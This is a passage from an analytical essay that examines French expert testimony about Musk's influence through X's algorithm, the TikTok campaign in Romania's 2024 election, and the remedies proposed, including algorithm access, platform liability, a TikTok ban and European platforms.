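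The experiment also cannot show that Musk designed the conservative tilt. Before he bought Twitter in October 2022, Huszár and colleagues had found that its algorithm favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied.

### "Bannon 3.0"

At the February 2025 hearing, Nathalie Oziol, a deputy of the left-wing La France insoumise, said that Musk had contributed to Trump's victory by manipulating X's algorithms and was now destabilising Europe. Benhamou replied that Musk could be considered "a Bannon 3.0" with colossal resources. He added that Europe was now an explicit target, as shown by the worrying new acronym MEGA, for "Make Europe Great Again". Prime Minister François Bayrou had voiced a similar concern a week earlier, saying in a television interview that Musk was creating a threat to democracies, according to The New Daily's *Elon Musk threatens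 democracies, French PM says* (2025).

Steve Bannon was a vice president of Cambridge Analytica before he ran the last months of Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2018 he tried, with little success, to unite Europe's nationalist parties in an organisation based in Brussels. Musk has similar ambitions in Europe and far more to offer such parties. He paid 44 billion dollars for Twitter and spent over 250 million dollars helping to elect Trump in 2024. The two men were not allies, and in January 2025 Bannon vowed to drive Musk out of Trump's circle.

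Musk posted the MEGA slogan, but this is poor evidence of an American plan because Viktor Orbán's government had already used the slogan for Hungary's presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2024.

In April 2026, Benhamou told the Assemblée nationale that Musk wants the end of the European Union. Musk had said so himself in December 2025, writing just after the European Commission fined X that the EU should be abolished and sovereignty returned to individual countries.

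Musk has also publicly supported European nationalists. In December 2024 he called the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) the only party that could save Germany, and he later defended it in the newspaper *Die Welt*. On 15 July 2026 he wrote that Marine Le Pen, a candidate in the 2027 French presidential election, was "France's last hope". Joubioux (2026) also recalls his support for the British far-right activist Tommy Robinson in *'Marine Le Pen is France's last hope', says Musk amid interference claims*. Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026) reports that by October Musk had 241.5 million followers and French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot was accusing him of online harassment campaigns against European leaders.

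### Opinions, algorithms and votes

Responding to the Le Pen post, Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, said Musk had the right to back her, but the authorities had to make sure that X's algorithm did not favour any candidate. Readers can discount an open endorsement, but not a hidden change to the algorithm, because they don't know what they would otherwise have seen.

David Colon told the February 2025 hearing that such a change had taken place. He said Musk had asked eighty engineers to change the recommendation algorithm to show his posts to everyone, including people who did not follow him, and to multiply the weight of each of those posts by a thousand. Colon gave no source, but the American newsletter Platformer had published the same figures in February 2023, relying on people inside the company. Platformer reported that Musk was angry that a post by President Biden about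 the Super Bowl had reached more people than his own. Musk's motive was vanity, but the episode suggests that nobody at the company could stop him from changing the algorithm for his own benefit.

Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two Australian researchers, looked for a similar change during the 2024 campaign. They compared Musk's posts before and after 13 July, the day a gunman shot at Trump and Musk endorsed Trump. Views per post rose by 138 per cent and reposts by 238 per cent, larger increases than for the other prominent accounts they examined. They saw this as a sign of possible algorithmic bias. But interest in Musk would have jumped that day under any algorithm, and X's limits on data access meant they could compare only a few accounts.

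French investigators have legal powers that researchers lack. The case against X began in early 2025, when the MP Éric Bothorel and a senior official at a public institution reported the platform to the Paris prosecutor's office over alleged manipulation of its algorithm for foreign interference. According to *France is investigating X over foreign interference*, the two offences under investigation that July were altering the operation of a data processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as an organised group. X denied the allegations, called the case politically motivated and refused to hand over its algorithm.

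By the time police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, the case had widened to include Holocaust denial and sexualised deepfakes produced by X's chatbot, Grok, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Borowski (2026), in *Will Elon Musk appear before the French courts?*, reports that the suspicion of interference in French political debate was still part of the case. Prosecutors summoned Musk for 20 April, but he did not appear.

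Investigating judges then took over. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that on 7 May the prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that can lead to a trial. Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) describes how Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, repeated the request in a book published in September. These requests don't establish that X altered its algorithm to favour anyone.

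There is even less evidence of an effect on votes. The AfD was polling at just under 20 per cent when Musk endorsed it and won 20.8 per cent in February 2025. In Le Pen's case, Musk was replying to a post claiming that her support had already soared. Oziol's statement that Musk's manipulation of X helped Trump to win goes beyond what Gauthier or Graham and their colleagues found. Musk's money may have helped Trump more than X's algorithm did.

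### Obama's endorsement and Musk's

Guillaume Bigot, a deputy of the Rassemblement national, accused the panel's side of a double standard. He said people regarded it as good interference when Barack Obama called on the French to vote for Emmanuel Macron in 2017, but regard it as bad interference when Musk takes a position on a European election. Bigot also recalled that American wiretapping of a French president had caused less indignation than Russian operations do. Arnaud Benedetti, editor-in-chief of the *Revue politique et parlementaire*, makes the broader charge that people speak of interference only when a foreigner contradicts the certainties of the ruling elite.

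Benhamou did not reply to Bigot. Colon said that a French law of July 2024 requires those who act for foreign interests to declare themselves, whether or not a state is behind the influence. He considers Russia the main threat because of the intensity and effects of its operations. Benoit said that Viginum looks for inauthentic, artificial or automated methods, whoever uses them.

Neither of them said whether Obama had interfered. By Benoit's standard, he had not. Musk's endorsements aren't interference either, as long as he posts under his own name and X treats his posts like anyone else's. Bigot is therefore right about the endorsements themselves, but his comparison leaves out that Musk owns the network he posts on, while Obama could not decide how many French people saw his video.

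### TikTok and the Romanian election

Benhamou told the same hearing that TikTok is a marvellous tool for the Russians, as Romania had shown. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist sympathetic to Russia, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with 23 per cent, though most polls had given him only a few per cent. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election, after the president declassified intelligence documents about Georgescu's online campaign.

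Viginum's analysis, published the day before the hearing, described coordinated accounts that filled TikTok with videos and comments containing the same keywords, which made the algorithm treat Georgescu as a popular subject. Influencers also received money to describe an ideal president without naming a candidate, and commenters then named Georgescu. Some of the influencers may not have known whom they were helping.

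Colon told the deputies that, according to Viginum, a TikTok campaign alone had taken Georgescu from 1 to 23 per cent. A study of accounts and videos can't establish this, because it can show how people promoted a candidate but not how Romanians would have voted without the campaign. The authorities excluded Georgescu from the new election in May 2025, but another nationalist, George Simion, won 41 per cent in the first round before losing the second. Many Romanians evidently wanted a nationalist president regardless of what TikTok had shown them the previous autumn.

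Who was behind the campaign is also disputed. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The intelligence documents mentioned some 25,000 TikTok accounts, but TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of that size. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general nevertheless accused Russia of a long disinformation effort in the country. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based only on classified intelligence.

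In Romania, the operators seem to have tricked TikTok's algorithm from outside, whereas Musk is suspected of changing X's algorithm himself. Nobody has shown that TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, helped Georgescu. Benhamou also said that anti-Russian videos are very hard to find on TikTok, but in 2022 Ukrainian footage was so common there that journalists called the invasion the first TikTok war.

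### Three empires

Benhamou sees these cases as connected. In February 2025 he said that Europe was, for the first time, at the meeting point of three empires, China, Russia and the United States, that had an interest in destabilising democracies. By April 2026 he had gone further, telling the Assemblée nationale that the three shared the aim of weakening Europe politically and democratically. Powers can have similar interests without pursuing the same aim, so the later claim needs more evidence.

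Russia fits this description best. It is at war with Ukraine, which Europe arms, and Viginum and others have documented in detail its covert campaigns against European governments.

China's aims are harder to equate with Russia's. China spies on European companies and has helped Russia withstand sanctions, but it also needs Europe as a market. Its influence campaigns often serve narrower purposes. In 2025, for example, French intelligence officials said Chinese embassies were disparaging the Rafale, a French fighter jet, to win arms sales for China.

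Benhamou's case about the United States has grown stronger since he first made it. Nine days after the February hearing, Vice President JD Vance told the Munich Security Conference that he worried less about Russia or China than about a threat to Europe from within, and he criticised the annulment in Romania. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 called for "cultivating resistance" within European nations to Europe's current course. Benhamou also said that former colleagues at the US State Department had told him of an order to block European digital laws. Reuters had reported something similar in August 2025, that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had instructed American diplomats to lobby against the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content and systemic risks. But this pressure is mostly public, which gives Europeans ways to respond that they lack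 against a covert adversary, and the administration maintains that it wants a strong Europe under different policies.

Musk is a further complication because he is not the American government. He left his post in the administration in May 2025 and quarrelled publicly with Trump within days. According to a paper from the École de guerre économique, a French business intelligence school, he seems to attack only institutions and leaders who act against his interests, while he treats Italy, where he was negotiating contracts, as an ally. Lex Zard compares his methods with Russia's "information violence" against Georgia in 2008, meaning false accusations that forced the government to spend its time justifying itself. The comparison holds where Musk spreads falsehoods about European leaders, but Russia's accusations accompanied an invasion.

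Cyrielle Chatelain, the Green deputy who questioned Benhamou in April 2026, accepted that three empires want to weaken Europe. But she objected that Europeans who share the empires' view of the world may also try to weaken other members of the Union, and said that Europe therefore has to defend its values against attacks from within. Benhamou had made part of this point in 2025, when he called Hungary a flagrant example of those who act for foreign interests inside Europe.

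## The remedies he proposes

Benhamou has proposed four remedies to French deputies: public access to recommendation algorithms, liability for what platforms amplify, bans on some platforms, and a European digital industry able to compete with American and Chinese companies. All four target amplification or the people who control it. They would not stop anyone from writing propaganda with a language model, which is consistent with his view that distribution matters most.

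He developed part of this programme in a 2025 report on AI and human rights, which his institute wrote with iDFRights, a digital rights institute headed by the former MEP Jean-Marie Cavada. According to the French trade publication ElectronLibre, the two men wanted to inform regulation and a European industrial policy for AI. Benhamou told the Assemblée nationale in April 2026 that his institute recommends a "third way" for Europe, between Chinese mass surveillance and American illiberalism.

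### Access to the algorithms

In February 2025 Benhamou told the Assemblée nationale that the major legal task was to obtain democratic access to algorithms, so that people can understand how the algorithms amplify certain content. Access would make manipulation easier to detect and prove, though it would not stop it directly. Musk had his own posts boosted in 2023, and the public knows this only because people inside the company talked to journalists.

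Benhamou did not specify who should have access, or to what. Reading the code is not enough, because trained models and data determine how it ranks a given post. X published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, but not those models and data. Gauthier and colleagues detected the conservative tilt of X's feed by running an experiment on its users, without relying on any of this material. Researchers need data and the freedom to run such tests more than they need source code.

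The DSA already provides for much of what he wants. The largest platforms must assess the risks they pose to elections, pay for independent audits and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission can demand explanations of an algorithm, and since October 2025 approved researchers can apply for a platform's internal data. Benhamou acknowledged in April 2026 that European laws allow audits, but said Europe had not carried any out. This is too sweeping, since the Commission ordered X in January 2025 to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system, and widened its investigation of the company a year later. It also fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But when Benhamou spoke, the Commission had not yet published a finding on whether X's algorithm favours a political side.

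### Liability for amplification

A platform that only hosts its users' posts is generally not liable for them unless it knows that they are illegal. Benhamou said at a hearing in 2025 that this exemption was meant to avoid stifling young companies, and that legislators should have settled the question ten years earlier. Claire Benoit of Viginum said at the same hearing that it was still legally unsettled whether X is a host or a publisher.

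In April 2026 he cited a precedent from New Mexico, where he said a court had ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. By his account, the court held that a platform is editorially responsible when its algorithm amplifies or plays down content, and that it is also responsible for deliberately seeking addiction. He compared the case to the fight against the tobacco industry and said that as case law it was devastating for the platforms, even if the sums were small.

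The New Mexico case was narrower than Benhamou's description of it. The state's attorney general sued Meta in 2023 for exposing children to sexual exploitation and misleading the public about the danger. On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. Meta announced an appeal, and a judge had yet to hear a separate claim that it had created a public nuisance. The jury did not decide that an algorithm turns a platform into an editor, and its verdict does not bind other courts. The finding on addiction that Benhamou described better fits a Los Angeles case in which another jury found Meta and YouTube negligent the same week.

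A 2024 ruling supports him more directly. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, which concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a choking "challenge", a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so the American law that shields hosts did not cover them. But the judges drew on a Supreme Court opinion that treats the selection of posts as constitutionally protected expression. If American courts treat a platform as an editor, it may become liable for its choices and also gain a constitutional right to make them.

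This kind of liability would be difficult to apply to elections. A child harmed by a platform can testify to a jury, but a feed that favours one candidate harms no identifiable person and may contain only lawful posts. Limits on addictive design would not necessarily correct this bias either, since the less divisive feeds that Stray and colleagues tested held X users' attention just as well.

Benhamou also said that Europe had mostly punished abuses of market dominance and had never dared to challenge the platforms' business model. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised recommendations were addictive enough to breach the DSA. Since October 2025, EU law has also restricted microtargeting by barring political advertisers from profiling people by sensitive data such as religion or health, and Meta and Google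 have stopped selling political advertising in the EU. These changes block the method Cambridge Analytica used, but not the one used in Romania.

### Banning TikTok

Benhamou told the Assemblée nationale that he had recommended a European ban on TikTok "in its present form" to an earlier parliamentary inquiry. He wants the company to cut its capital and technology ties to its Chinese owner. This would end China's access to Europeans' data and its possible influence over what they see. He once said that Chinese intelligence would be guilty of professional misconduct if it did not use the data for spying.

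His main precedents are India and the United States. India banned TikTok in 2020 after a deadly clash on its border with China, and many Indian users moved to Instagram and YouTube. A European ban would probably also benefit American platforms, which Benhamou distrusts as well. In the United States, ByteDance ceded control of TikTok's American service to a joint venture in January 2026. One of the venture's main investors is Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump. Taking control from ByteDance can therefore reduce Beijing's influence but still leave users exposed to a politically connected owner.

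Benhamou also said that since the EU banned the Russian state media RT and Sputnik in March 2022, the idea of prohibiting certain platforms was no longer abnormal. But banning TikTok would restrict far more speech, because it carries the posts of millions of Europeans, whereas RT is a state-controlled publisher.

He acknowledged to the Assemblée nationale in February 2025 that Europe would have to weigh the risk of infringing "briefly, temporarily" on a certain form of free expression against the risk to democracy. Temporary bans can last, however. The EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT in July 2022 partly because it was temporary, and the EU has kept renewing it.

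Shortly before, Benoit had warned the same deputies that hostile actors try to wear democracies down until those democracies restrict their own freedoms. David Colon likewise said democracies had too often reacted by limiting liberties, which increased distrust and supported the claims of authoritarian regimes. Their warnings don't rule out every ban, but they mean that a government should first show that the platform does serious harm and that milder measures would fail. Benhamou's example of harm is Romania, where nobody has established how many votes the TikTok campaign changed.

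The French government has already blocked TikTok once, in New Caledonia, for two weeks during deadly riots in May 2024. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in April 2025 that the block was illegal. The judges accepted that exceptional circumstances can justify a block, but only for a limited period and only if no less restrictive measure is immediately available. The government had set no end date and had not tried anything milder.

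Brazil has used suspension to make a platform obey the law. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026) describes how a Supreme Court judge blocked X on 30 August 2024, after the company refused to suspend accounts linked to the attack on Brazil's institutions and closed its local office. X complied, paid 28.6 million reais in fines (about 4.8 million euros) and was back online on 8 October. Anyone who evaded the block, including ordinary users, risked a fine of 50,000 reais. But the suspension had a clear condition for ending, which Benhamou's "temporary" infringement lacks.

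European law makes this hard to copy. The DSA allows a court to suspend a platform only as a last resort, and a Brazilian law professor, Luca Belli, told the inquiry that the process would take years. Chatelain wants French courts to use a national law for grave and repeated violations. Judges refused to use it against the shopping site Shein, which had removed the illegal products, because they considered a full suspension disproportionate.

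### Has Europe enforced its laws?

In April 2026, Chatelain asked Benhamou whether the real problem was applying European law, since American companies were already subject to it. He replied that the political will was lacking. He told the Assemblée nationale that the most severe sanctions in the DSA and in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, had never been applied. He concluded that American companies are in reality not regulated, because no sanction has changed how they operate.

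By then the Commission had imposed three fines under the two laws. In April 2025 it fined Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million under the DMA, which permits fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each fine was less than 0.2 per cent of the company's annual revenue. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros under the DSA. Chatelain reports that Thierry Breton, who helped to write the law as a commissioner, told the inquiry that such a sum was derisory for companies worth hundreds or thousands of billions. The fine was tiny compared with the rest of Musk's fortune, but X itself reportedly took in a little under three billion dollars in 2025, which would make the fine about 5 per cent of its revenue, against a DSA ceiling of 6 per cent.

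Benhamou is right that the Commission had not used the maximum penalties, but wrong that sanctions had changed nothing. The Commission fined Meta for making Europeans choose between paying and accepting fully personalised advertising. In December 2025 Meta agreed to offer them a version that uses less of their data, which is relevant to the first step of his argument. According to Chatelain, the Commission also found in April 2026 that the DMA had led companies to change their designs and contracts, although it was assessing its own work.

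He argues more convincingly that enforcement is timid because European governments fear a "kill switch", meaning that Washington could cut selected organisations off from American digital services. This has already happened to individuals. Nicolas Guillou, a judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services and payment cards after the United States sanctioned him and other judges there. France's competition authority told the inquiry that the Commission had faced repeated demands to relax its rules in return for lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. A few days after the fine on X, Breton learned that the United States had barred him from entry, though he did not claim that the fine had led to the ban. The Commission kept issuing decisions under this pressure, so dependence has made European law harder, but not impossible, to enforce.

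### Would European platforms protect elections?

Benhamou's answer to this dependence is industrial policy. In 2025 he said that "any law can and will be evaded" as long as Europe has no industry comparable to giants such as TikTok or X. He added that defending human rights and the integrity of elections now depends on building such an industry. In 2026 he called European competitors the only real sanction. To create them, he wants public authorities to favour European suppliers, competition regulators to allow more mergers, and the EU to borrow jointly to invest in technology.

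Chatelain doubted that a European giant could compete without copying its rivals' model of locking users in and exploiting their data. She cited the oil company Total as a large French business that the public authorities cannot control. Henri Verdier, formerly France's ambassador for digital affairs, raised the same objection when speaking to her inquiry: "It is not enough to change the nationality of the tyrant."

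Benhamou accepted that European giants would probably create the same problems of monopoly and tax avoidance. But he said Europe could contain them, because they would not have a foreign government behind them trying to weaken Europe.

His reply is strongest on who controls a platform. An owner who lives and does business in Europe cannot easily ignore a summons as Musk did in Paris, and Washington would have no reason to retaliate on their behalf. European ownership offers less protection against abuse by Europeans themselves. In Hungary, businessmen close to Viktor Orbán bought much of the press during the 2010s, and EU law did not prevent it. European ownership also would not keep out covert campaigns like the one in Romania, whose operators could try the same on a French or German network.

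Benhamou also did not explain how a new social network would attract users whose friends and favourite accounts are all on other networks. When Chatelain asked how a European product could win over people used to American ones, he named health, energy and sustainable development as promising fields. Strong European companies in those fields might make governments less afraid of a kill switch, but they would not give voters another place to follow politics.

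### What the inquiry adopted

The inquiry published its conclusions in July 2026. Chatelain lists foreign interference first among six kinds of digital vulnerability, but the inquiry did not study it, because it had only six months and the foreign affairs committee had recently covered the subject. None of the inquiry's 29 proposals would ban TikTok or open recommendation algorithms to scrutiny.

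One proposal is a Buy European Act, which Benhamou had called for in April, as had many others. Chatelain wants it for cloud services and software, to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. She rejects reproducing the American model in Europe and prefers open-source software that no single company controls. Her position on liability is closer to his. She proposes that associations be allowed to file data protection complaints without a mandate from each victim, and that prosecutors use criminal law against platforms and their executives.

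Benhamou's most direct answer to Musk's power is for public institutions to leave X for decentralised networks, which no single owner controls. Germany's defence and foreign ministries left X in January 2025, and Dutch government communications directors have recommended closing 28 official accounts.

In support of this proposal, Chatelain writes that networks such as X can change the outcome of an election. The researcher David Chavalarias had told her inquiry that X's feed could change the opinions of up to 15 per cent of independent voters. He cited the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, which measured opinions but not votes. He later corrected the figure to 10 per cent, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.4 to 19.6 per cent.
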